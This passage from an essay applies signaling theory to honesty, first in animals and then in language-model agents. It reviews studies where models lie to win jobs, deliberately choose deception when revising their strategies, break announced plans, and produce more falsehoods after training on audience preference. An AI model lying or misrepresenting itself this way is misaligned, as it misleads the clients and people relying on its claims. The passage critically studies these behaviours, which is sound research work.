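With a frozen receiver, as with the overseer that inspected a fixed share of reports, every weak worker should lie if the fine is below the required level, and none should if it is above. With evolving clients, the size of the fine has no lasting effect on the share of false claims. An experimenter who tested fines with only one of these arrangements could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

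Fixed audits can also leave clients better off. Suppose F = 4 and an outside rule makes clients check 25% of claims. Lying stops, and clients earn a total of 29.3 from the 30 strong workers after paying for the checks. Clients that evolve their own rate of checking earn 26.7. They can't reach the better result by themselves because, once lying has stopped, any client that skips its checks saves money and loses nothing. Such clients would spread, and the liars would return.

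The formula assumes that a liar can pay the fine. An agent can't lose more than it has, so a fine of 99 may deter no more than a fine equal to its balance. In the Bidding Arena, an experiment with competing language-model agents, nothing verifies what the agents claim, so v is zero and no fine would be large enough to deter lying.

### Attacks on animals with altered signals

Some animals seem to punish dishonest signals. Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have black markings on their faces, and those with more broken patterns tend to be larger and of higher rank. The markings seem easy to produce, so it is unclear why weak wasps don't have broken patterns too. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, altered the patterns with model-airplane paint. Dominant wasps showed considerable aggression toward low-ranking wasps with altered markings,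 according to Scientific American's *Honest Wasps*. The paint itself was not the cause, because fights did not get worse when it preserved a wasp's natural pattern, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*.

Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that wasps detect a stranger's misleading face by comparing it with the stranger's behavior. They painted some wasps to look stronger, gave others a hormone treatment that made them behave more dominantly, did both to a third group, and did neither to a fourth, the controls. Each wasp then spent two hours with an untreated rival it had never met. Across 81 trials, wasps that only looked stronger received more aggression than any other group, while those that both looked and behaved stronger received no more than the controls.

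When wasps behaved dominantly but had weak-looking faces, rivals did not attack them more but were less likely to submit, so more of these contests ended without a winner. An accurate signal of strength therefore benefits strong wasps too, because it settles contests sooner.

Ligon's *Chameleon Color Change Communicates Conquest and Capitulation* (2015) used the same idea. Male veiled chameleons brighten when they are aggressive and darken when they submit. Ligon painted males in bright or dark colors and staged 54 contests with unpainted opponents. Opponents were more likely to approach and attack a male whose behavior did not match his paint.

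This evidence is weaker than the evidence from wasps. Ligon analyzed only the 27 contests that had a clear winner and loser. Paint and behavior together explained about 1% of the variation in whether an attack occurred, before allowing for differences between individual males. A mismatch also seemed to increase total aggression, but that effect disappeared when Ligon left out one unusually violent contest.

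Some of the mismatched males were dark but approached their rivals, so opponents attacked males that understated their aggression as well as males that overstated it. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a similar result in a cooperative fish. Fish with artificially darkened facial stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and those with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. Receivers in these species may react to any inconsistency, not just to lies that harm them.

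None of these experiments measured how many offspring the attacked animals left. They show that a false signal can provoke attacks, which F requires, but they don't show that F is large enough to keep the population honest.

### Who pays for punishing

Attacking a liar takes time and risks injury. If every honest animal benefits when liars are punished, each would do best to leave the punishing to others. Selection should then remove punishers unless punishing benefits them directly.

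Tibbetts and Izzo argue that it does in wasps. A rival that looks strong but behaves weakly is probably beatable, so a wasp that keeps fighting may win a higher rank than one that trusts the face. What looks like punishment would then be a by-product of testing the rival. This would also explain why wasps don't always test. In short contests over something of little value, they go by the face alone, whether or not it is accurate, but they challenge rivals in longer contests and over more valuable resources. Clients should likewise check when they would lose more from a mistake than from checking.

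In the hiring game, the effect of a fine depends on who receives it. If the client keeps it, checking brings in an extra F for every liar caught, so the share of false claims falls to k/(d + F). With k = 0.1 and d = 1, a fine of 1 reduces it from 10% to 5%, and a fine of 4 reduces it to 2%. In that case, a larger fine does reduce lying permanently. But if the client has to pay to impose the fine, it does better to turn the liar away without one. Clients that do this would replace those that punish, F would fall to zero, and weak workers would lose nothing by lying.

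In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, Clark and Kimbrough (2017) simulated agents that profit from punishing dishonesty. The 3,000 agents belonged to three castes of different strength, and in a fight between castes the stronger one always won. An honest loser gave up 25%, 50% or 75% of its resources, depending on the winner's caste. A loser that signaled dishonestly gave up 25 percentage points more. When an agent ran low on resources, a new one took its place and copied the signaling rule of the richer of two random members of its caste. The agents had no memory of past encounters and no preference for honesty.

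The share of agents that signaled dishonestly fell from 85% at the start to almost none after two million encounters. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the model's four main settings, lying still disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of the strongest caste continued to lie. At a tenth of the original settings, the strongest caste did not change. Clark and Kimbrough suggested that milder punishment allows a stable mixture of honesty and lying, and that an agent's social position affects how long lying lasts.

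The simulation supports the second conclusion better than the first. The four settings included the agents' initial resources and what an agent loses by fleeing, as well as the punishments. At a tenth of the original settings, an average of one agent in the strongest caste died per run, compared with about 10,000 at full settings, so selection barely operated. Also, in the program as described, an encounter changes only the receiver's resources, so a liar gains nothing directly from being believed. The surviving liars may therefore have lasted because selection was slow rather than because lying helped them.

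### Meeting again

Repeated dealings can deter lying even when no one checks signals or penalizes liars. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, showed that signals that take little effort can stay honest between individuals whose interests conflict, if the same individuals keep meeting. A lie may succeed once, but others then stop believing the liar, who loses the later benefits of being believed. They applied this to the quiet calls that female rhesus macaques give when they approach one another peacefully.

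Suppose that a worker and a client in the hiring game expect to meet n more times, and that chance decides afresh each time whether the worker is strong. The client trusts the worker's claims until one proves false, then never hires that worker again. An honest worker earns x on average at each meeting. A weak worker that lies gains 1 now but gives up n·x in later earnings. Honesty is therefore at least as good as lying when

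n·x ≥ 1.

To have a reason to be honest, the worker must expect at least 3.3 more meetings if 30% of its jobs suit it, or at least two if half do. A worker that knows it is at its last meeting has no reason to be honest. Neither does a worker that is always weak, because an honest reputation would never get it a job.

With *reputation*, the worker can also lose the trust of clients it has not yet met. If a share g of its future clients hear about a lie, honesty requires g·n·x ≥ 1. A worker that expects ten more meetings, with x = 0.3, would stay honest if at least a third of those clients found out. Clients would need to know which worker they were dealing with, but they would not need to meet the same worker twice.

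A liar that can return under a new name loses nothing if clients trust newcomers. Clients could protect themselves by refusing to hire newcomers at first. For a new name to be worth less than a lie, the refusal would have to last at least 1/x meetings, or four when x = 0.3. Honest newcomers would lose those meetings too.

Copying raises the same problem in a population of AI agents. If each copy starts with a clean record, agents that inherit a habit of lying can win a few jobs in every generation before clients notice. A lie can also harm the liar's descendants if they inherit its record. Replacing the clients can erase the record too, unless the new clients inherit what the old ones learned.

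Siberian jays seem to trust only former companions. They live in small groups in northern Sweden and give a special call when they see a perched hawk. Neighbors sometimes give this call when there is no hawk, to get at a group's food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recordings of the call to breeding birds that were feeding alone.

| Caller | Average time until the listener left | Average time until it returned |
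|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Unknown bird, same experiment | 9.2 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbor | 20.1 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Unknown bird, same experiment as the neighbors | 15.2 seconds | 132 seconds |
| No call | 45.1 seconds | 68 seconds |

The listeners had last lived with the former group members two to five years earlier. Whether the two birds were related made no detectable difference, although that experiment included only 12 birds. Neighbors were also familiar, since neighboring groups met briefly about once a day, but listeners trusted them no more than strangers.

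False calls were common enough to justify the distrust. The researchers observed one about every five days but saw a jay encounter a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, which is roughly 50 false calls for each encounter. The jays still left sooner after a stranger's call than when they heard nothing, as expected if ignoring a true call could be fatal.

The jays treated strangers much as they treated known rivals, even though the strangers had never had the chance to lie to them, so they were not simply keeping track of who had lied. Clients would have to treat newcomers the same way if names were easy to change. Cunha and Griesser could not tell whether the jays remembered individual voices or recognized calls that resembled their own group's. If the jays relied on resemblance, a good enough imitator could exploit that.

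### Reputation among language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied reputation in evolving populations of language-model agents that played the Donor Game. In each round, the program paired 12 agents at random and made one of each pair the donor. The donor could give away any part of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Everyone would end up richer if all donors were generous, but each donor would be better off keeping its resources.

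Agents began with 10 units and played 12 rounds. They never met the same partner twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to repay it. The donor saw what share the recipient had given away in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. It could therefore tell a stingy agent from one that had refused to help someone stingy.

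Vallinder and Hughes ran groups of twelve agents for ten generations, five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The richest half survived each generation. Six new agents replaced the others, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores.

| Model | Trend over ten generations | Change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
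|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More cooperation | +4.35% | 0.06% | Rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little change | +1.23% | 14.29% | Fell substantially |
| GPT-4o | Less cooperation | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Even with Claude, only three of the five populations became cooperative. Their first generations donated 50% to 54% on average, while those of the other two donated 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population has to start above some threshold of generosity, which is plausible but hard to establish from five runs.

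When donors could see only the recipient's last donation rather than a longer record, cooperation grew less in Claude's populations, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. This could be because the longer record let donors judge whether a refusal had been justified, or because it gave them more information about how generous the population was.

In the version with punishment, a donor could spend some of its resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude's populations became richer with this option, although they almost never used it. The threat alone may have deterred selfishness, but the five runs varied so much that the gain could also be due to chance. Gemini's agents punished often and became poorer, as expected, since punishment destroys resources instead of transferring them to the punisher.

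It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. Claude's best run had only six generations in which the survivors had been more generous than the agents that disappeared. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may have tended to write generous strategies regardless of which ones had succeeded. Unlike the arithmetic market, the Donor Game had no control populations in which chance decided who survived.

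The study shows that some language-model populations can sustain cooperation between agents that never meet again, given a record of past behavior. It provides no direct evidence about honesty, because the agents sent no messages. The program supplied a record that was always accurate, and no agent could change its name, deny a past refusal or spread a rumor about a rival. Vallinder and Hughes propose letting recipients write reviews of donors, which would give agents an opportunity to lie. Donors would then have to decide whose reviews to believe.

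## Deception in language-model agents that compete

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a strong reason to lie and, unlike the Donor Game, an opportunity to do so. They concluded that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when such agents compete and revise their own strategies. Their experiment looks much like the hiring game, but it lacks most of the features that would make it a test of evolution.

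### The Bidding Arena

In the Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's job. Each has a private profile that lists its real abilities, prices and deadlines. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days and at least $3,500, and the other is a senior developer who needs 10 days and at least $6,500. Ying and colleagues designed the profiles so that neither bidder was a perfect match, which makes both of them weak workers in the hiring game's terms.

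The client is a copy of GPT-4o that sees only what the bidders say. It is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which one offers better terms, and which sounds more trustworthy. Another copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compares each statement with the bidder's profile and counts the false claims. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices, and their counts of false claims had a correlation of 0.89 with the auditor's.

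Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios and tested six models. The instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves in one condition and didn't mention deception in the other. A bidder went through a five-round session, read the result and the client's feedback, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. The table shows results for the condition that didn't mention deception.

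| Model | Jobs won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood, before → after | False claims per session, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |

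Before any revision, the models lied in at least 84% of sessions, so the arena can't show how deception emerges among honest agents. After revision, the average share of jobs won rose from 6% to 37%, while false claims rose only from 3.3 to 3.7 per session. When the instructions allowed deception, Qwen's share rose from 12% to 56% while its false claims fell from 3.88 to 3.82. More lying can hardly explain such large improvements. The revised agents may have told more persuasive lies, or they may just have written better bids.

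The "before" win rates come from contests in which each bidder sent a single proposal. In those contests, the average win rates of the first and second bidders add up to only 8% to 10%, so the client must have chosen neither bidder most of the time, although it was instructed to name a winner. In the arena's longer debates, the two rates always add up to 100%. If the revised agents competed in a format that usually produced a winner, some of the average rise from 6% to 37% came from the format. Few of the revised agents won more than 50% of the time, the rate expected for evenly matched bidders when the client always chooses one of the two.

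### Honest guidance without honest agents

In a smaller experiment with 10 scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues gave two groups of agents advice before the agents revised their strategies. Deception-guided agents read that winning mattered more than ethics. Honesty-guided agents read that they should not lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, although the arena did not track reputations. A neutral group received no advice. The basic instructions allowed all three groups to deceive.

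Honesty-guided Gemini won every job, while deception-guided Kimi won 90%. This doesn't contradict the claim that deception wins, because the honesty-guided agents were not honest. Under honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, about as many as Kimi made when guided to deceive (5.5) and more than the neutral agents made (about 3.7). Ying and colleagues interpret the high number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of falsehoods. Honesty guidance did reduce the share of turns containing a falsehood, to about 40%, compared with 70% for deception-guided Kimi. The experiment couldn't measure how well honesty competes because it had no group that told the truth.

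The researchers then took strategies developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of these contests. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. Ying and colleagues concluded that deception is a general skill, whereas honest strategies work only in the scenario where they were developed. A lie would plausibly transfer well, since an agent can promise to meet any client's requirements without knowing anything about the job. But the same client, with the same criteria, judged all ten scenarios. Such promises might have transferred less well to clients that had learned to distrust them.

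### Whether the deception was evolutionarily stable

In Ying and colleagues' experiment, one bidder revised its strategy once while its rival kept the old one, which is closer to learning from a single experience than to evolution. The experiment had no population and no copying, so it could not test whether lying was evolutionarily stable. That test would require a few honest agents to compete in a population of liars, where agents leave copies according to their success.

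Lying might well pass the test in this arena. Suppose the client always picks the bidder that promises more and chooses at random when promises are equal. Two honest bidders each win half the time, and so do two liars, but a liar always beats an honest bidder. A rare honest agent among liars would therefore win nothing. Yet once everyone lies, agents win no more often than they did when everyone was honest, because each job still has only one winner. A bidder's gain against an unrevised rival is therefore weak evidence of what it would gain if every bidder had revised.

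This result depends on the client being a frozen receiver: it lost nothing when a bidder missed the deadline, and it never changed how it judged promises. If clients bore a loss d from bad hires and the more successful clients left more copies, clients would come to rely less on promises as lying spread. Deception could therefore be stable in the Bidding Arena but not in a market where clients adapt.

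It is also unclear what caused the revisions, because almost every agent had lost before it revised, so nearly all the feedback was about a loss. A control group that received results unrelated to its performance would show how much the models change their bids regardless of the feedback. This would resemble the populations in the arithmetic market where chance decided who survived.

The experiment shows that these models lie readily when no honest bid can meet the requirements, even if nobody has suggested lying. They can also choose deception deliberately when they revise a strategy. In the neutral group's written reflections, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When the agents later assessed their own statements, neutral and honesty-guided agents identified all their deceptive ones, while deception-guided Gemini and Qwen missed about 30%. Some called their lies a tactic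 or "bluffing". An experimenter who starts with such agents will have many lies for selection to act on.

### Lies that follow the incentives

Other experiments measured deception without any selection or revision. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) borrowed their approach from signaling theory and preregistered their predictions. Eight models played simple games in which each player chose between two options. The model chose first, in private, and then sent the other player a free message. Taylor and Bergen counted the message as a lie when it stated the option the model had not chosen. The usual instructions did not mention deception.

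The standard condition used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins exactly when the other loses. Other conditions used a *stag hunt*, in which both players did best by making the same risky choice, and a game in which nobody could earn anything. In another condition, the model sent its message after the other player had moved, so a lie couldn't affect the outcome. The table totals the results for all eight models, each of which played 144 times in each condition.

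| Condition | Lies in 1,152 games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 217 | 19% |
| Stag hunt | 172 | 15% |
| All payoffs zero | 64 | 6% |
| Matching pennies, message sent after the other player's move | 50 | 4% |
| Matching pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 108 | 9% |

The models lied about four times as often when the message could still influence the other player than when it could not. The difference was statistically significant for five of the eight models. This is consistent with signaling theory, although no selection took place during the experiment. The models had presumably acquired this sensitivity in training.

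The stag hunt results fit the theory less well. Free messages should be honest when both players want the same outcome, but only one model, Claude Opus, lied significantly less in this game than in matching pennies. In 164 of the 172 lies, a model said it would take the risky option and then took the safe one. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were being cautious. Announcing the risky option might lead the other player to choose it, but the safe option gave the model the same payoff whatever the other player chose. By the functional definition, such a message is a deceptive signal only if the sender gains from its effect.

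These models were also poor strategists in matching pennies. The players' interests are completely opposed, so messages should carry no information at equilibrium. A player who chose both options equally often and always announced a choice would then lie half the time. Llama 3 came close, at 49%, but the other seven models lied in 0% to 28% of games. Their truthfulness probably came from training rather than from the game's incentives. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced GPT-4 Turbo's lies from 23 to 0, but Llama 3's only from 71 to 58. These are older models, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

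In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues also found that deception depended on the game. They had three models play six repeated games in groups. Before each action, an agent stated its plan privately and then made a public announcement. The same model always did what it announced in some games and almost never did in others. Where deviations were most common, over 90% of them were already in the agent's private plan. A model's lie rate in one game is therefore a poor guide to its lie rate in another, so testing a new set of payoffs requires a new experiment.

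### Broken announcements that may not be deception

Many measures of lying can't distinguish a lie from a sincere announcement followed by a change of mind. Recording agents' private plans solves this problem. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini play a game about managing shared resources. The agents could build up industries and armies, attack their neighbors and use up a common environment. Each agent announced whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone, and the researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did.

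Agents contradicted 44% of their announcements when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% when the instructions permitted it. The 44% figure probably overstates deception, because armies could grow or shrink between an announcement and the attack, so even a sincere agent might have had good reason to change targets. The increase of 21 percentage points is better evidence of deception, because sincere changes of plan should be about as common with or without permission to lie.

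Most of that increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another, which doubled from 17% to 34%. Agents almost never promised peace and then attacked (0.4% to 2% of announcements), although that lie would seem to benefit them most. The models may have learned to avoid open betrayal more than misdirection. It is unclear whether the lies harmed the agents that received them, because in runs without information about reputations, more agents survived when lying was permitted (40%) than when it was not (26%).

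Reputation had less effect than the theory predicts. When agents could see how truthful their neighbors had been, the overall lie rate barely changed, although promises of peace became even more reliable. But the agents' instructions stayed the same throughout each game, and liars left as many copies as anyone else. Reputation could therefore reduce lying only if the models anticipated its consequences, which is a stricter test than the theory requires. The result weakens the prediction that a visible record will deter lies immediately, but it doesn't show what would happen after many generations.

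*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether nine models would keep to announcements assigned to them. The experimenters told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, and the model then chose an action in a one-shot game. Models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases, with averages ranging from 29% for the smaller Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities, but no model chose its message to influence anyone, so the results measure how strongly a prior commitment binds a model rather than how often it would try to deceive.

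The models broke promises 73% of the time on average when doing so would benefit the agent without harming the group, but 38% of the time when it would benefit the agent at the group's expense. A payoff table for the agent alone would not show this difference, which suggests that a model may give some weight to other agents even when instructed to maximize its own payoff.

With most models, agents that broke a promise rarely wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it. In *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, agents planned their deviations. The difference may be because that experiment required agents to state their plans. An experimenter who searched agents' reasoning for an intention to deceive could therefore find it in one design and miss it in the other.

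Even deliberate deception may not help an agent. In *Among Us*, no kind of deception predicted who won, although games in which more players were ejected had more equivocal statements (a correlation of 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to growing suspicion, but games with more ejections also had more meetings, and so more opportunities to speak. The experiment had no truthful impostors for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much deception contributed to the impostors' success. Still, its results show why experimenters shouldn't infer that selection would favor deception just because it is frequent.

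### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also select among a model's outputs and train the model on the ones that win. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news. Twenty readers, simulated by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between two messages about the same subject. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the one most readers preferred.

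In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The table shows how this changed the model's success against its untrained version and the share of its messages that GPT-4o judged to contain misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
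| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a 188.6% increase from a low base. False content increased in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In the sixth, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. Training also made Llama more persuasive to human readers, not only simulated ones. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

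This experiment is closer to natural selection than the Bidding Arena. The model produced varied messages, readers chose among them, and training passed on traits of the winners. For a trait that a message either has or lacks, one round of such selection changes its share as follows:

new share = old share × (success of messages with the trait / average success)

Suppose that 5% of messages are false, and that readers choose false messages 60% of the time and messages overall 50% of the time. Then 6% of the winning messages are false (5% × 60/50). If the model reproduced the winning messages faithfully, five rounds at the same advantage would raise the share to about 12%. If no messages were false at the start, the share would stay at zero, whatever readers preferred.

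This is a simple case of the *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It equates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, plus any change in copying. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the equation also describes reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. In simulations, the equation tracked the trait closely. Traits spread when they were correlated with the reward, even though the reward depended only on answer quality. Traits that no answer displayed could not spread.

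Falsehoods could spread in El and Zou's models without persuading anyone, as a by-product of selection for style, if confident and vivid messages happened to contain more errors. An experimenter could test this by comparing messages that differ only in whether a claim is true. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would also show how much false content training adds by itself.

Training resembles evolution in more than this equation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which a model's probability of producing an answer grows in proportion to both that probability and the answer's advantage, plus random noise. This resembles the replicator dynamics, with the model's possible answers as the population. Some standard learning rules also approach the replicator dynamics as each update becomes very small, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision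 Process?* (2026). The hiring game's predictions should therefore roughly hold for trained agents too, as long as receivers also learn, which El and Zou's readers did not.

Training may also favor broad habits over specific ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a reward, with behaviors that earn rewards without such reasoning. In the toy model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

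The toy model's reasoning could extend to lying, although the model itself does not cover it. A worker that learns to promise clients whatever they want can do so in every job, whereas a skill such as building an online shop is useful only in some. If clients are credulous, a greater variety of jobs may therefore favor lying. This would explain the transfer that Ying and colleagues observed better than any inherent fragility of honesty would, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying only the jobs.

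### Where the biology may not carry over

A language model needs only a few words to claim to be an expert, whereas a deer needs months to grow large antlers. The cost of making a false claim, c_W, is therefore close to zero unless someone imposes one. Without shared interests, checks or reputation, claims between strangers should then have almost no effect. At the hybrid equilibrium, if a false claim cost a thousandth of what the job is worth, clients would hire only one in a thousand of the agents that claim to be experts.

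Words take little effort to produce, which weakens any prediction that honesty will arise among AI agents through differences in how hard signals are to produce, as it may have with antlers or peacocks' trains. Such predictions apply only where a claim requires work that strong agents find easier, such as a calculation or a working sample. The ease of producing words doesn't weaken the predictions about kinship, checks or reputation, which never depended on signals being hard to produce.

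Habits from training can hide these effects for a long time. The models in Taylor and Bergen's games often told the truth even when messages were free and interests were opposed, while those in the Bidding Arena lied from the start. According to Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's most common behaviors the most, so the habits it starts with shape what it learns.

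In the hiring game, the agents' starting habits can greatly change how quickly lying spreads. Suppose that clients hire every worker who claims to be strong, claims are free, 30% of workers are strong, and earnings are added to a baseline fitness of 1. A lying rule, which always claims strength, earns 1 on average, and a rule that claims it only when true earns 0.3, so lying rules leave 2/1.3 = 1.54 times as many copies. If one rule in a thousand is a lying rule at the start, half of the population will have one after 16 generations. If 30% are lying rules at the start, this takes two generations. Predictions about the lie rate after a fixed number of generations are therefore weak unless the experimenter has measured the starting habits.

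If a language model rewrites the agents' rules whenever they reproduce, its habits can also change how common lying becomes in the long run. In the control populations of the arithmetic market, rewording alone seemed to make prompts more careful. If rewording similarly turned a tenth of lying rules into honest ones each generation, lying in this example would level off at 71% instead of reaching 100%. A model that tended to add boasts would have the opposite effect. This bias weakens predictions that lying will completely disappear or take over, but experimenters can measure it by choosing at random which agents reproduce.

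Biological mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, but an agent in the Bidding Arena revised its strategy after reading that it had lost and considering what would have won. Such directed revisions may find a useful lie quickly. They may also introduce the same lie in many agents at once if those agents run on the same model and have had similar experiences.

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists rare alternatives but may not survive such a coordinated change. Suppose that honest claims are stable in the hiring game, with c_S = 0.9 and c_W = 1.2. If most weak workers suddenly began to lie, both they and the clients that believed them would lose. If clients responded by hiring fewer than 90% of claimants, strong workers would lose by claiming too, and honest signaling could collapse before the liars disappeared. With c_S = 0, strong workers would keep claiming as long as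 any clients hired claimants, so the honest equilibrium would be much harder to upset.

Agents that revise themselves can also invent options that the theory left out. The hiring game gives a worker four rules, none of which includes forging a test result or persuading a strong worker to share its files. If such an invention reduced the cost of a false claim to below 1, it would undermine the honest equilibrium, which none of the four original rules could do. Predictions of lasting honesty therefore depend on how completely the experimenter has listed the ways to lie. The predicted response of receivers is less vulnerable to this problem, since clients that keep losing money should stop listening regardless of how workers lie.

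A reasoning agent can start lying without inheriting a new rule. The robots that hid food changed how they used their lights over generations of selection, but the models in Taylor and Bergen's games changed how often they lied when a sentence in the instructions changed the order of play. Such an agent responds to the goals it reads about, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how many copies it leaves.

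The difference matters most for the predictions about relatedness. Suppose an agent is prompted to win jobs, and an experimenter pairs it with a client that has the same prompt. Lying harms the client and so reduces how many times the prompt is copied, but the agent may still lie to win the job. Selection can reduce this lying only by favoring prompts that lead agents to reason differently. High relatedness should therefore reduce lying over many generations, but it may have no effect in the first few.

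Reasoning can also make agents more honest when lying carries no penalty. The warning about reputation in the Bidding Arena reduced the share of turns with a falsehood even though no agent could lose its reputation. In the theory, a fine deters lying only if liars pay it often enough. Language-model agents may respond to the threat alone, at least until selection favors those that ignore empty threats. An early fall in lying after an experimenter announces a fine is therefore weak evidence that the fine is large enough.

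Copies of an agent may also survive or die out together. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), all copies of an agent follow the same policy and face the same situation in each generation. If the situation doesn't reward what they do, the whole lineage disappears, however many copies there are. Animals that carry the same gene usually face more varied circumstances, so some are likely to survive.

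Suppose that a lying rule multiplies by 1.2 in each generation if clients don't catch it and leaves no copies if they do, and that clients have a 10% chance of catching it. If clients catch each liar independently, the rule grows by 8% per generation on average. If clients share a list of fraudulent prompts, so that one discovery exposes every copy, the rule has only a 35% chance of lasting ten generations, even though its average payoff is the same. The thresholds for costs and fines given earlier are therefore less reliable, because they compare average payoffs. When copies are caught together, a smaller fine or less frequent checking may be enough to keep lying from lasting.

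## Which settings an experiment should vary

The theory makes firm predictions about only some of the dozens of things an experimenter could change in a population of language-model agents. These predictions are about the lie rate averaged over many generations, because the rate in the first few depends mostly on the habits the agents start with.

### Ten settings and their predicted effects

Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that clients evolve, x = 0.3, b = d = 1, c_S = 0, c_W is between 0 and 1, and workers and clients meet once. Claims are free in the rows on checks, penalties and repeated dealings.

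| Setting | Predicted effect on the lie rate | Shape | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of interests: the share s of the client's gains and losses that the worker also receives | None until s reaches (1 − c_W)/d, then near 0 | Threshold | Weak workers still lie when s is well above that value |
| Cost of a false claim (c_W) | None below 1, near 0 above 1 | Threshold | The rate falls steadily as c_W rises from 0.2 to 0.6, or liars stay common at 1.2 |
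| Cost of a true claim (c_S) | None while it stays well below both c_W and 1 | None | Honest workers begin to lie when c_S falls to 0 and c_W stays at 1.2 |
| Client's loss from a weak worker (d) | Falls from 0.43 at d = 1 to 0.21 at 2 and 0.14 at 3 | Downward slope | Tripling d leaves the rate unchanged |
| Share of strong workers (x) | Rises from 0.25 at x = 0.2 to 0.43 at 0.3 and 0.67 at 0.4 | Upward slope | The rate stays flat or falls |
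| Price of a check (k) | Rises from 0.05 at k = 0.1 to 0.11 at 0.2 | Upward slope | Cheaper checks leave the rate unchanged |
| Penalty for failing a check (F) | None if clients evolve their own rate of checking; if a rule fixes the share v, lying stops above (1 − v)/v | None, or a threshold | With evolving clients, a larger penalty reduces lying for good |
| Repeated dealings under a fixed name (n more meetings expected) | Near 0 once n is above 1/x, which is 3.3 | Threshold | Lying is as common with ten expected meetings as with one |
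| Evolving or frozen clients | With clients frozen to hire every claimant, 1 if c_W is below 1 and 0 if it is above | Switch | Honest workers and liars coexist indefinitely with frozen clients, or d affects lying there |
| Starting share of liars | None on the long-run average | None | Populations that differ only in their starting share keep different averages |

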